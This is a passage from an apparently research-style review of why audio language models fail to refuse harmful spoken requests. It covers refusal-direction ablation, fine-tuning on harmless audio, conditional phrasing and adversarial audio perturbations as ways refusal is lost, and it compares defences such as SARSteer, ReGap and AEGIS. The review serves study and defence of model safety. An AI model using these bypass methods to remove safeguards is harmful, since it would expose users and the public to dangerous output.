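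Reshaping the activations reduced harmful answers in every format and raised over-refusal by an average of only 0.88 points. That average may be too low, because the models were trained on the same kind of harmless question used to test over-refusal. GPT-4-Turbo wrote both sets by rewriting harmful questions. The method also lowered Qwen-Audio's score for helpful conversation from 6.03 to 5.43 out of 10, though it hardly changed the other two models' scores.

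### Fine-tuning on harmless audio

Models can also become less likely to refuse spoken harmful requests when the training data contains nothing about safety. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on harmless recordings, such as a question about when the polio vaccine was developed. They too froze the audio encoders and trained LoRA matrices in the backbone, then tested the models on spoken AdvBench requests.

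The researchers fine-tuned the models on different subsets of the harmless data, chosen at random or for their similarity to harmful requests. When the subsets came from 6,083 spoken factual questions, the largest increases in attack success rate were from 4.62% to 87.12% for Kimi-Audio, from 7.69% to 32.12% for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 0.19% to 37.69% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Scores on a spoken reasoning test changed by at most 5.3 points, so the models had not broken down in general.

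The size of the effect varied widely. Kimi-Audio reached 87.12% after training on the quarter of the questions closest in meaning to harmful requests, but only 5.38% after training on a random quarter. Adding café noise to the first set lowered the rate to 0.96%. The tables give one figure per condition, so they don't show how much of this variation would also appear between repeated runs. The models are also hard to compare because Kimi-Audio was trained at ten times the learning rate of Audio Flamingo 3, and for five passes instead of three.

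#### Audio compared with transcripts

The researchers repeated the training of two models using written transcripts of the same questions. For Audio Flamingo 3, training on a quarter of the data raised the attack success rate on speech to 20.19% when the questions were spoken, but lowered it to 2.12% when they were written. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was higher after training on written questions (16.35%) than on spoken ones (9.42%). The audio itself can therefore weaken a model's refusal of spoken requests, but in some models ordinary text fine-tuning weakens it too.

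Roh and colleagues report no tests on written harmful requests, so we don't know whether training on harmless audio weakened refusal throughout the backbone or only for speech. The last two rows of the first table differ on this point.

#### Refusal projections before and after

The internal measurements used a direction fitted to separate spoken requests the original model had refused from those it had complied with. At layer 26, near the end of the backbone, Audio Flamingo 3's average projection onto this direction for harmful speech fell from about 186 to 34 after training on a quarter of the spoken questions, with an attack success rate of 20.19%. It fell to 8 after training on three quarters, with a rate of 32.12%. After training on a quarter of the transcripts, the projection stayed close to its original value.

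For Qwen2.5-Omni, the direction is much less reliable because the original model had complied with only one of the 520 requests. The average for compliance is therefore a single activation, which includes everything peculiar to that request. The projection fell from about 310 to 37 with a quarter of the audio and to 42 with a quarter of the transcripts, although the transcripts produced more harmful answers. Attack success also stayed below 10% even though the projection fell by nearly nine tenths, so the projection is a poor indication of how close this model was to complying.

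The researchers conclude that the models still detect harm but stop refusing. Their main reason is that the frozen encoder gives the same output before and after training. But Foo and Lee's ablations suggest that refusal depends on a contrast in the backbone, which is the part that changed here. The words are still available to the backbone, but it may no longer recognise the request as harmful. Probing the backbone for harm before and after fine-tuning would test this.

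The effect of a system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests is better support. The prompt lowered the attack success rate on AdvBench from 65.58% to zero in one fine-tuned version of Kimi-Audio, and to below 1% in the other two models. The models must have kept some ability to recognise harm, unless the prompt also made them refuse harmless speech, which the study didn't measure.

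### Whether missing examples explain failed transfer

One objection to the first version is that missing spoken examples don't explain why strong text refusal fails to transfer to speech. A backbone that refuses 98% of harmful written requests can already recognise and decline them. If the front end delivered speech in a form that the backbone treats like text, the backbone would need no spoken examples. Something else must differ in LLaMA-Omni, such as how far modality drift moves its activations.

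Peng and colleagues blame both insufficient safety training on audio and an architecture that fails to carry text safety over to speech. In their t-SNE plots of LLaMA-Omni's final layer, harmful and harmless requests separate when written but form one cluster when spoken. But final-layer activations largely reflect the answer the model is about to give, so the single cluster may only reflect that the model answers everything. The architecture also can't be the whole explanation, because DiVA and Qwen2-Audio feed continuous audio vectors to the backbone too, and they reliably refuse harmful spoken requests.

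The objection is right that a lack of examples is a condition for failure, not a mechanism. It would be decisive if models that reliably refuse spoken harmful requests had never seen such a refusal in training, but this is hard to establish. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 were trained on outputs from their own backbones. If the training data contained even a few harmful requests, the backbone would have refused them, and the adapter would have been trained on those refusals even though nobody had set out to collect them.

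Retraining LLaMA-Omni's adapter and backbone on three sets of equal size could settle this: ordinary spoken questions with helpful answers, the same set with some questions replaced by spoken refusals, and a third set with those refusals in writing. If only the spoken refusals helped, their absence from the original training data would be a good explanation. If all three versions still complied with harmful speech, the problem would more likely lie in how the adapter encodes speech for the backbone.

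## Whether the measured signals track harm, refusal or wording

Most of the internal evidence for the competing explanations comes from directions and probes fitted to the difference between two groups of requests, so it also depends on any unintended differences between the groups. Foo and Lee compared natural commands with templated harmless requests. Ablation at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni changed the refusal margin by −7.10, but some of this large effect may reflect the difference in phrasing.

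### What remains with natural harmless requests

To check this, Foo and Lee refitted the layer-16 direction with naturally worded harmless requests from XSTest. Ablating the new direction changed the margin by −1.79 (95% confidence interval −1.88 to −1.70), which divides the ratio of refusal openers to compliance openers by about 6. The original ablation divided it by about 1,200.

The refitted direction still had a larger effect at layer 16 than at layer 8, where it changed the margin by only −0.03 and random directions again had no effect. The new layer-16 effect is below 3.55, the minimum Foo and Lee required to count a layer as part of the causal band, but they had set that minimum at half of the original effect of 7.10.

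Foo and Lee also fitted directions to the difference between two sets of harmless requests. Across eight such splits, the average size of the change in margin was 0.47 and the largest was 1.89, which means the other seven averaged about 0.27. They call the result ambiguous under a decision rule they had fixed in advance. The original direction's change of −7.10 is far outside this range, but the refitted direction's −1.79 is inside it. If the two tests are comparable, a rank test gives a p-value of at least 2/9 (0.22), so the refitted effect isn't clearly larger than the effect of a contrast between harmless requests.

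However, the refit may also understate the role of refusal, because the alarming words in XSTest's harmless requests may already push a model towards refusing them. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation drives refusal and the second is irrelevant to it. Harmful requests average (6, 0), templated harmless ones (0, −2.5) and alarming harmless ones (4, −2.5). Ablating the direction fitted with the templates removes about 5.1 of the 6 units that drive refusal in an average harmful request. Ablating the direction fitted with the alarming requests removes only 2.3, because the irrelevant coordinate makes up a larger share of that direction. The measured effect falls by more than half even though the refusal mechanism is the same.

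Tests with two other synthetic voices support the same conclusion. Foo and Lee report changes of −2.86 and −2.93 for XSTest's safe requests, compared with −6.75 and −7.58 for the corresponding unsafe ones. Their brief description suggests that these figures measure the effect of ablating the direction while the model processed those requests. If so, ablation affects harmless requests about 40% as much as harmful ones. That would be odd if the direction represented only harm, but not if it pushed the model towards refusing. Foo and Lee accordingly call the direction "refusal-linked rather than harmfulness-specific".

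### Refusal that depends on grammatical mood

In text models, wording affects refusal directly, so it is more than a nuisance that better prompt pairs would remove. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 100 harmful and 100 harmless commands in seven other forms, including questions, statements and conditionals. They tested 16 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, making ten attempts per request. In every model, conditionals were the most likely to get a harmful answer in at least one of the ten attempts, with success rates 15 to 71 percentage points higher than for commands.

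To test whether the models had failed to recognise the harm, the researchers used a score similar to Zhao and colleagues' harm score, fitted only on commands. It classified requests with about 70% accuracy in all eight forms. The rewording evidently didn't remove what this score detects, although with a 30% error rate it could miss a partial loss.

They then looked for the cause in Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. They searched the early layers for features that differed between commands and conditionals and would raise the projection onto the refusal direction at layer 15. One of these, in layer 5, was automatically labeled as representing imperative verbs and commands. The table shows how often changing the strength of this feature, or of a similar one in two larger models, changed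 the model's response.

| Model and layer | Harmful, answered → refused (%) | Harmless, answered → refused (%) | Harmful, refused → answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | 100 | 49 to 66 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 11 | 97.2 | 57.5 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 5 | 98.2 | 43.6 | 3.1 |

The first two result columns come from strengthening the feature and the last from weakening it. In Gemma, three randomly chosen features, set to the same strength, made the model refuse only 18% of the harmful requests it had answered. The near-perfect rates are partly due to selection, because the researchers chose the features and their strength by their effect on the refusal projection. The automated labels are only rough descriptions.

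Command form alone does not cause refusal. Three models refused at most 1% of 60 everyday commands, which, unlike the harmless requests in the table, were not chosen to be borderline. Klerings and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on harm and command form together. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports a similar interaction, in which strengthening a harm direction made models refuse instructions but gave stories darker themes.

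Training data could produce this dependence. In three open training sets, 59% to 87% of prompts ended with a command. When Klerings and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 base model with safety examples written only as commands, harmful requests phrased as conditionals succeeded 85% of the time over ten attempts. With varied safety examples, the success rate for conditionals was 8%, but the rate for commands rose from zero to 23%.

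### Mood in a direction fitted from speech

Suppose that, along some direction, harm adds 2 to a request's projection, command form adds 3, and the two together add 1 more. The four kinds of request then have these projections:

| | Other form | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 3 |
| Harmful | 2 | 6 |

The measured signal differs by 6 between harmful commands and harmless requests in another form, but by 2 or 3 when the requests have the same form. The average effect of harm is therefore 2.5. More than half of the difference of 6 comes from the command form, and adding more recordings or new categories of harm would not remove that part.

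Random directions are a poor control for this problem because they contain almost none of the command component. If command form helps cause refusal, ablating it lowers the margin and adding it to a borderline harmless request raises the margin, so a direction dominated by command form could pass both of Foo and Lee's main causal tests. Four of the five models they tested have backbones from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, in which Klerings and colleagues found such features.

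The transfer from text to speech has the same limitation. Each recording has the same wording as its text version, so a direction that represents command form could transfer just as well as one that represents harm. Foo and Lee's paraphrases changed most of the words, but a paraphrased command can still be a command, and they don't report checking grammatical form. Switching to XSTest wouldn't solve this if most of its harmless requests are questions, because the refitted direction would still reflect the difference between commands and questions.

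Speech adds intonation, which can help distinguish a question from a command. A synthesiser may give every templated sentence a similar rhythm. A direction fitted on speech could include these cues, unlike one fitted on text. No published test has shown whether intonation affects refusal in these models.

Aspects of form other than grammar might also matter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, refused open-ended questions about hazardous subjects lay closer to the refusal direction than multiple-choice questions did. Its results for a Qwen model were only suggestive.

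### Readable at layer 8, used at layer 16

Wording could also explain the AUROC of at least 0.997 at layer 8, where ablation changed the margin by only about −0.10. Foo and Lee calculated this AUROC on 177 held-out pairs from the same categories and template bank as the pairs used for fitting, so a direction that responded only to the templates would have scored almost perfectly. Liao and colleagues' probes have a similar problem if they detect the style of a jailbreak.

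Even a direction that separates two groups perfectly can have the opposite of the intended effect on behaviour. In Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues' *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Gemma 2 2B received questions about real entities and invented ones, such as the capital of a non-existent country. From layer 5 on, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. The difference-of-means direction did too, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. A second direction, taken from the model's output vocabulary, separated the groups almost as well but was nearly perpendicular to the first. Many different directions can therefore separate the same groups, and a high AUROC doesn't show which one the model uses. The experiment concerned hallucination in small text models, so it shows only that a direction can separate groups well and still fail to control behaviour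 as intended.

The model might also use the signal at layer 8 even though ablating it there has a weak effect, because later layers may restore what ablation removes. Foo and Lee found that ablating layers 8 to 15 together had 85% of the layer-16 effect, which is consistent with such self-repair. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from text models of refusal features that stay inactive until an experimenter suppresses earlier ones.

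The refusal signal might instead form later. Suppose layer 8 contributes 1 unit to a projection of 6 at layer 16, and the layers in between contribute the other 5. Without self-repair, ablating layer 8 leaves a projection of 5. With full self-repair, the later layers contribute 6 and restore the original projection. The joint ablation can't distinguish these cases because it included the influential layer 15. A cleaner test would ablate only layers 8 to 13 and compare what later layers add with and without the ablation.

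### From the first word to the whole answer

The refusal margin describes only the first output token, and changing it doesn't always change the answer. Foo and Lee let the models write up to 512 tokens after ablation and used an automated classifier to identify harmful answers. The expected margin in this table is the baseline plus the change. It is a rough estimate because those two values come from separate runs.

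| Model | Margin before ablation | Change | Expected margin | Refusals turned into harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | −0.25 | 75% |
| Voxtral Mini | 4.08 | −5.56 | −1.48 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 5.43 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 8.18 | −6.03 | 2.15 | 0% |

Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with high margins, so most of their answers may still have opened with a refusal after ablation. But margins don't explain all the results, because Voxtral's expected margin is lower than Qwen2.5-Omni's, yet ablation produced fewer harmful answers in Voxtral. The same mismatch holds between DeSTA2.5 and Ultravox.

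A model may also begin helpfully but write something harmless. When Klerings and colleagues weakened the command feature in Gemma, the model answered 23% of the harmful requests it had refused, but gave harmful answers to only 8%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that pruning a text model's weights could impair its ability to write harmful content while leaving refusal intact, or impair refusal while leaving that ability intact. If audio models work similarly, removing refusal makes a harmful answer possible but doesn't guarantee one.

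The margin's sign matches the judges' labels most often when the margin is large. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the two agreed for 97% of outputs with a margin above 3 or below −3, but for only 70% of the 60 ablated outputs, whose margins were near zero. Overall agreement was 81%, which implies about 87% for the 120 outputs without ablation. However, Foo and Lee used a different judge for each group. The judge for the ablated outputs checked for harmful content, so a harmless answer that opened with "Sure" could count as a disagreement.

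Agreement may also depend on how the model opens its answers. All 300 recorded refusals from Qwen2.5-Omni opened with "I'm", and none of its 180 compliant answers began with "I". Foo and Lee haven't repeated the comparison for the other models, which may open their refusals differently.

### More than one refusal direction

Ablation may also fail to change an answer because other directions still support refusal. Joad and colleagues fitted directions in three text models for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models phrased the refusal.

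Ablation gave a different picture. The table shows the share of refused harmful requests that the models no longer refused.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | Gemma 2 9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 11 | 0.9 to 73.5 | 14.1 to 39.1 | 0.0 to 14.1 |
| Fitted on a mixture of all 11 | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The researchers infer that the 11 kinds share a common component and that each also has its own parts. Their figures for single directions need some caution, because they write that refusals of harmful requests collapse when the main safety direction is removed, but their table gives only 1.8% for that direction in Gemma. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) supports the idea of separate parts in the same model, since ablating the features aligned with one kind of refusal selectively reduced refusals of that kind.

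Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They trained each direction to cause refusal when added and to permit harmful answers when ablated, while changing little else. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which directions have these effects. A cone contains every combination of its basis directions with non-negative weights:

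$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\mathbf{b}_i \;:\; \lambda_i \geq 0\Big\}\setminus\{\mathbf{0}\}.$$

Directions at right angles are not necessarily independent, since ablating one reduced how strongly later activations expressed the other. The researchers therefore searched for directions that stayed unchanged when they ablated the others, and found several. Ablating more of these together made Gemma 2 2B give more harmful answers, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference-of-means direction. Ablating difference-of-means directions from several layers did not bring a similar increase.

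The text and speech directions in Qwen2.5-Omni are about 40 degrees apart, but both could lie in the same refusal cone, in which case the angle wouldn't mean that speech weakens refusal. A request could also have a normal projection onto one refusal direction but a weakened projection onto another that is equally important. If other refusal directions remained after ablation, they could explain why Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 still gave few harmful answers, though nobody has looked for such directions in an audio model.

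### A design that separates the four

A better experiment would vary harm, wording and medium separately and measure refusal as an outcome. Klerings and colleagues' 100 harmful requests and their 100 harmless counterparts are a good starting point. Presenting each as a command and as a conditional, in both text and speech, would give 800 prompts. The spoken prompts should use the same voices throughout and include some human recordings. Before scoring refusal, researchers should ask the model in a separate trial to repeat each recording, and set aside those it can't repeat.

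To tell whether a signal tracks harm or refusal, the model must refuse some harmful requests and answer others. Qwen2.5-Omni refused all of Foo and Lee's harmful spoken requests, but phrasing requests as conditionals may change that. A model that refused 70% of the 400 harmful prompts would produce 280 refusals and 120 answers, compared with the 32 prompts per group that Joad and colleagues used.

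For each layer and position, the activation $\mathbf{h}$ can then be split into parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = \boldsymbol{\alpha}_p + H\boldsymbol{\beta}_H + W\boldsymbol{\beta}_W + M\boldsymbol{\beta}_M + R\boldsymbol{\beta}_R + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

$\boldsymbol{\alpha}_p$ is the average for a pair of matched requests and accounts for their shared subject. $H$ is 1 for a harmful request, $W$ for a command, $M$ for speech and $R$ for a refusal, and each is 0 otherwise. Each $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ is the direction for one factor with the others held fixed, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is what remains. Adding terms such as $HW$ would test whether harm and command form reinforce each other.

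The refusal direction is the hardest to estimate because researchers can't randomly assign which requests the model refuses. The most useful requests are those the model refuses in one version and answers in another, since the subject and the harm stay the same.

How well harm and refusal can be told apart also depends on the position and layer measured. Zhao and colleagues found that harm was clearer at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the template, so the experiment should record both positions. *HARC* (2026) reports that harm and refusal directions are closely aligned at middle depth in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and diverge most in late layers, so a test at layer 16 alone may not separate them. By contrast, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in a multilingual model, the harm direction was nearly perpendicular to the change that accompanied refusal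 at every layer.

Next, researchers would ablate each direction on held-out requests and judge the full answers separately for refusal and harm. The controls should include random directions and directions fitted between harmless groups of the same size. If ablating the wording direction lowers refusal of harmful commands, wording is part of the refusal mechanism and not just a flaw in the data. Orthogonal directions can still interact, so researchers should also check whether removing one changes the projection onto another in later layers.

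One more condition would put a silent clip beside the typed request. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that simply attaching an image can change whether vision-language models refuse, and silence affected some audio models in Yang and colleagues' tests. For requests with a harmful answer in speech, the explanations then predict different results:

| Reason for the harmful answer | Harm score, compared with text | Refusal score, compared with text | Refusal of text with silence |
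|---|---|---|---|
| Speech loses the harmful meaning | Lower | Lower | Unchanged |
| The model registers the harm but does not refuse | Same | Lower | Unchanged |
| Any audio weakens refusal | Same | Lower | Lower |
| The wording avoids refusal in both media | Same | Same | Unchanged |

Refusal rates alone would not separate the first two rows, as *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out for encoded prompts. The scores could, but only if the harm score also identifies harmful requests that the model answers. Otherwise, a low harm score might mean only that the model didn't refuse.

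## What successful repairs do and do not show about the cause

If an explanation is right, correcting the fault it describes should make the model refuse again. Several research groups have built defences on this reasoning, so each defence can also be used to test the explanation behind it.

| Defence | Developers | What it does | Explanation behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSteer | Lin and colleagues | Adds a vector derived from a written refusal | Speech offers no usable safety direction, but text does |
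| OmniSteer | Wang and colleagues | Adds a refusal vector shared by several media | The refusal signal shrinks when a request combines media |
| ReGap | Guo and colleagues | Subtracts modality drift | Drift makes the refusal direction less reliable |
| AEGIS | Liao and colleagues | Strengthens refusal when a detector finds risk | The model registers harm but does not refuse |

All four reduced harmful answers in their developers' own tests. That is already a reason for caution, because the explanations behind them differ.

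### How the four defences work

For SARSteer, Lin and colleagues recorded activations for 100 harmful spoken requests, then repeated this with "I cannot assist with that." added to the typed part of the prompt. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$. To limit over-refusal, they removed the part of it that lies along the ten directions in which activations for harmless speech vary most. With these directions as the columns of $U$,

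$$\hat{\mathbf{v}}_\perp = (I - UU^\top)\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}.$$

In the two-dimensional example, if harmless requests varied only along the first coordinate, a vector of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). SARSteer adds a tenth of the remaining vector while the model writes its response. Attack success on spoken FigStep requests fell from 51.6% to 10.8% in Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 10.0% in Kimi-Audio. It fell proportionally less in two newer models, from 42.0% to 31.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 34.0% to 30.0% in Voxtral Mini, and these two models each refused only 0.8% of the harmless rewrites.

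OmniSteer starts from one refusal vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ per medium or combination of media and finds the single direction that fits them best:

$$\mathbf{u} = \arg\max_{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert = 1}\sum_i (\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{v}_i)^2.$$

At each steered layer, a small network uses the activation to calculate how much of this direction to add. The networks are trained to raise the projections of harmful requests onto the direction above a set value and keep those of harmless requests low. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of spoken HarmBench requests that received a safe answer rose from 83.5% to 97.5%, but acceptance of harmless BeaverTails speech fell from 86.0% to 76.0%.

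ReGap uses the self-rectification score described earlier to choose between two preset strengths of drift correction. It applies the stronger one when the score resembles that of a harmful request.

AEGIS leaves the original weights frozen and changes activations in later layers by

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\, g\, BA\mathbf{h},$$

where $g$ is the detector's risk score between 0 and 1 and $A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices. If the score passes a threshold, AEGIS raises the strength $\alpha$ step by step until the model meets a refusal criterion. With training examples from the same benchmark as the test, the average unsafe rate across six models fell from 17.9% to 0.4%. Refusals of harmless spoken XSTest requests rose by an average of 6.3 points. In Gemma 4 E4B they almost doubled, from 10.8% to 21.2%.

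### Why adding refusal works for many causes

In the linear approximation used earlier, adding a refusal vector $\mathbf{r}$ with strength $k$ changes the refusal margin to

$$G'(x) \approx G(x) + k\,\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}.$$

The second term doesn't depend on why $G(x)$ was low. Suppose a model answers three harmful requests, each with a margin of −2. It misheard one, drift weakened the refusal signal in another, and its training never covered the third. Adding 3 to every margin makes the model refuse all three, along with any harmless request whose margin was above −3.

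AEGIS keeps increasing the strength of its intervention until the model refuses. Its low unsafe rate therefore shows that the detector flagged most jailbreaks and that the adapters can produce refusals, but not that a broken link between harm and refusal caused the original answers.

Two results from Lin and colleagues support the same point for SARSteer. SARSteer reduced attack success on spoken FigStep from 62.8% to 15.2% in the version of Qwen2-Audio without instruction tuning. That model had refused harmful and harmless requests about equally often, so it had little working refusal for speech to disrupt. They also computed the vector from harmless speech, with and without the written refusal. This vector still lowered attack success to 27.6% in the instruction-tuned Qwen2-Audio and to 6.8% in Kimi-Audio, so a vector can evidently reduce harmful answers without containing information about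 what goes wrong in harmful speech.

Adding refusal doesn't always work, though. When Guo and colleagues steered MiniCPM-o 4.5 with a text refusal vector, the attack success rate for audio combined with text rose from 35.2% to 50.6%.

#### How the strength changes the evidence

Wang and colleagues added the text refusal vector to Qwen2.5-Omni at three fixed strengths. The table averages their results for text combined with images, audio and video. The last column is the mean of the other two percentages.

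| Strength | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests accepted (%) | Balanced score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 95.2 | 87.1 |
| 0.02 | 91.9 | 93.7 | 92.8 |
| 0.05 | 94.5 | 80.0 | 87.3 |
| 0.10 | 99.9 | 38.8 | 69.4 |

At the highest steering strength, the model refused nearly every harmful request but accepted only 38.8% of harmless ones, so it distinguished the two less well than it did without steering. This would look like the most successful repair if only harmful requests were counted.

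The weakest setting is more informative. For text combined with audio, it raised refusal of harmful requests from 83.7% to 95.8%, while acceptance of harmless ones fell only from 98.3% to 97.0%. A small change was enough to correct about three quarters of the failures, and few harmless requests were close enough to the refusal threshold to be refused as well. This suggests that the model hadn't completely lost the difference between harmful and harmless requests. That difference may have been partly one of subject rather than harmfulness, because the researchers collected the harmless requests separately. The result also doesn't explain why the harmful requests had fallen short of the threshold.

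#### Whether the repair also helps typed requests

A repair for a fault specific to speech should help spoken requests more than typed ones. OmniSteer did not do this in Qwen2.5-Omni, where safe answers on HarmBench rose by 17.0 points for text and 14.0 for speech. It seems to have made the model more cautious with both.

SARSteer comes closer to passing. When Lin and colleagues applied it to the text model Qwen2, attack success on typed FigStep requests barely changed, going from 10.0% to 10.4%. With SARSteer, Qwen2-Audio had a similar rate on speech, 10.8%. But Qwen2 is a separate model that already refused most of these requests, so it had less room to improve. Running the typed and spoken versions of each request through Qwen2-Audio would be a fairer test.

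### Restoring the projection or removing the drift

ReGap and an older method, ShiftDC, test two different accounts of how another medium might weaken refusal. ShiftDC compares a request's activation $\mathbf{h}_o$ with the activation $\mathbf{h}_t$ of a text version and undoes the part of the shift that lies along the refusal direction. At full strength,

$$\mathbf{h}'_o = \mathbf{h}_o - \big(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top(\mathbf{h}_o - \mathbf{h}_t)\big)\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

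For the written request at (4, 5) and its spoken version at (6, 1), this moves the spoken version to (7.2, 2.6) and raises its projection from 4.4 to 6.4, the written request's value. ReGap instead subtracts the part of the average shift perpendicular to that direction.

Guo and colleagues ran both methods and plain refusal steering. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on 1,000 examples from VLGuard, a safety dataset for requests with images. The first three numeric columns show attack success rates, and the last shows accuracy on MMAU, a test of audio understanding.

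| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Audio (%) | Audio with text (%) | AJailBench (%) | Audio understanding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.6 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 66.0 |
| Refusal steering | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 15.0 |
| ShiftDC | 1.0 | 27.2 | 22.2 | 3.2 |
| VLGuard fine-tuning | 37.4 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 64.0 |
| ReGap | 8.9 | 25.8 | 17.0 | 66.8 |

ShiftDC has the lowest attack success on audio, but this is weak evidence that speech directly lowers the refusal projection, because ShiftDC also made the model almost useless for audio questions. Its score of 3.2% is well below what random guesses on multiple-choice items should get, so most of its answers must have been invalid or refusals. Guo and colleagues blame unstable or meaningless output. Blanket refusal is another possibility, since AJailBench counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, and the attack success rate with ShiftDC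 was still only 22.2%.

The collapse doesn't refute the account either. In principle, restoring a harmless request to its text projection should leave it harmless, but Guo and colleagues adapted ShiftDC from vision-language models and sometimes had to use a synthesised description of the audio as the text version, which could be a poor match for music or background sound. They also tuned its strength on a collection of harmful requests, where refusing everything looks ideal. In Qwen3-Omni, ShiftDC halved attack success on audio from 20.8% to 10.4%, while audio-understanding accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 71.2%. ReGap reduced attack success to 8.8% and kept accuracy at 76.8%.

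ReGap's results are better evidence about drift because the model still works. However, MMAU doesn't test harmless requests that sound alarming. Lin and colleagues found that a defensive prompt raised Qwen2-Audio's refusals of harmless FigStep rewrites from 21.6% to 63.6%, but lowered its score on a general audio test only from 7.43 to 7.31 out of 10. ReGap could also make the model refuse more harmless requests without much change in its MMAU score.

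For requests that combine audio and text in MiniCPM-o, ReGap's correction is zero when the request looks harmful, as mentioned earlier, and −0.10 when it looks harmless, which adds drift. The detector recognised 99% of harmful requests in this format, so nearly all of them should have passed through unchanged, but attack success still fell from 35.2% to 16.6%. If these settings are right, the fall also doesn't fit ReGap's explanation, because no drift was subtracted.

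Fine-tuning on VLGuard's images and text lowered attack success on audio by 19.2 points and hardly affected audio understanding. So even if models lack spoken safety examples, they can improve somewhat without new ones. This is consistent with a shared refusal mechanism, but also with a general increase in caution.

### Undoing a disturbance whose cause is known

*SPIRIT* links repair to cause more clearly, because the researchers created the fault themselves by adding small, optimised changes to recordings of harmful requests. In their test, Qwen2-Audio gave no harmful answers to the original recordings but answered the altered ones harmfully about 79% of the time. Random noise had no such effect, so the particular pattern of the changes mattered.

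The defence, called activation patching, finds the neurons that respond most to the alteration and replaces their values with those from a clean recording. The researchers tried this in both the audio encoder and the language model. Patching 5% of neurons in the language model blocked most attacks. In a separate test on ordinary audio, answer quality was 6.80 out of 10 with this patching and 6.77 without a defence. Removing noise from the recording before giving it to the model blocked 99.2% of attacks but lowered quality to 6.28.

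The safety and quality results for patching come from different set-ups. The researchers measured safety using replacement values from the true clean recording, which a real system wouldn't have, but measured quality using values from a denoised version. They also counted an answer as safe if it lacked certain phrases, so meaningless output could also be counted as safe.

Within those limits, the experiment supports the claim that the added changes cause the loss of refusal, since introducing them removes refusal and undoing their effect on part of the model largely restores it. It provides little evidence about why a model might answer an unaltered harmful spoken request, because no such failures occurred in this test.

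### Several defences on one model

Defences are hard to compare across papers because the papers use different models, requests and judges. Liao and colleagues tested seven defences on Qwen2-Audio with the same recordings. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on each benchmark and the percentage-point change in refusals of harmless spoken XSTest requests.

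| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Change in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55 | 16.70 | 42.45 | – |
| Yang and colleagues' reshaped activations | 11.61 | 26.32 | 38.71 | +11.33 |
| OmniSteer | 12.21 | 17.02 | 42.96 | +0.80 |
| ALMGuard | 13.09 | 22.73 | 43.55 | +12.00 |
| SARSteer | 4.43 | 6.13 | 26.91 | +41.60 |
| Defensive system prompt | 9.73 | 26.96 | 33.94 | +12.00 |
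| Transcription with Whisper | 12.15 | 31.09 | 3.17 | +1.40 |
| AEGIS | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | +5.30 |

AEGIS did best, even on benchmarks held out of its training, but its developers ran the comparison. They also retrained the reshaping method, OmniSteer, ALMGuard (another defence for audio models) and SARSteer on AEGIS's data. SARSteer needs no training in the usual sense, so they presumably recomputed its vectors. The system prompt and Whisper needed no retraining.

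These conditions may not suit the other methods. OmniSteer combines refusal vectors from several media, whereas Qwen2-Audio accepts only text and audio. Yang and colleagues paired each harmful question with a close harmless rewrite, but the harmless examples for AEGIS were general instructions and prompts from another benchmark. Lin and colleagues found no benefit from the reshaping method either, though they trained it on only 100 samples. If a defence fails after someone else retrains it, the failure is therefore weak evidence against the explanation it was based on.

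SARSteer raised refusals of harmless requests from 36.8% to 78.4% in Liao and colleagues' tests, but in Lin and colleagues' tests on the same model, it improved the balance between refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. The difference may be partly due to XSTest, which contains more alarming words than an ordinary set of questions. The recomputed vectors may also have behaved differently.

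### Transcribing the speech first

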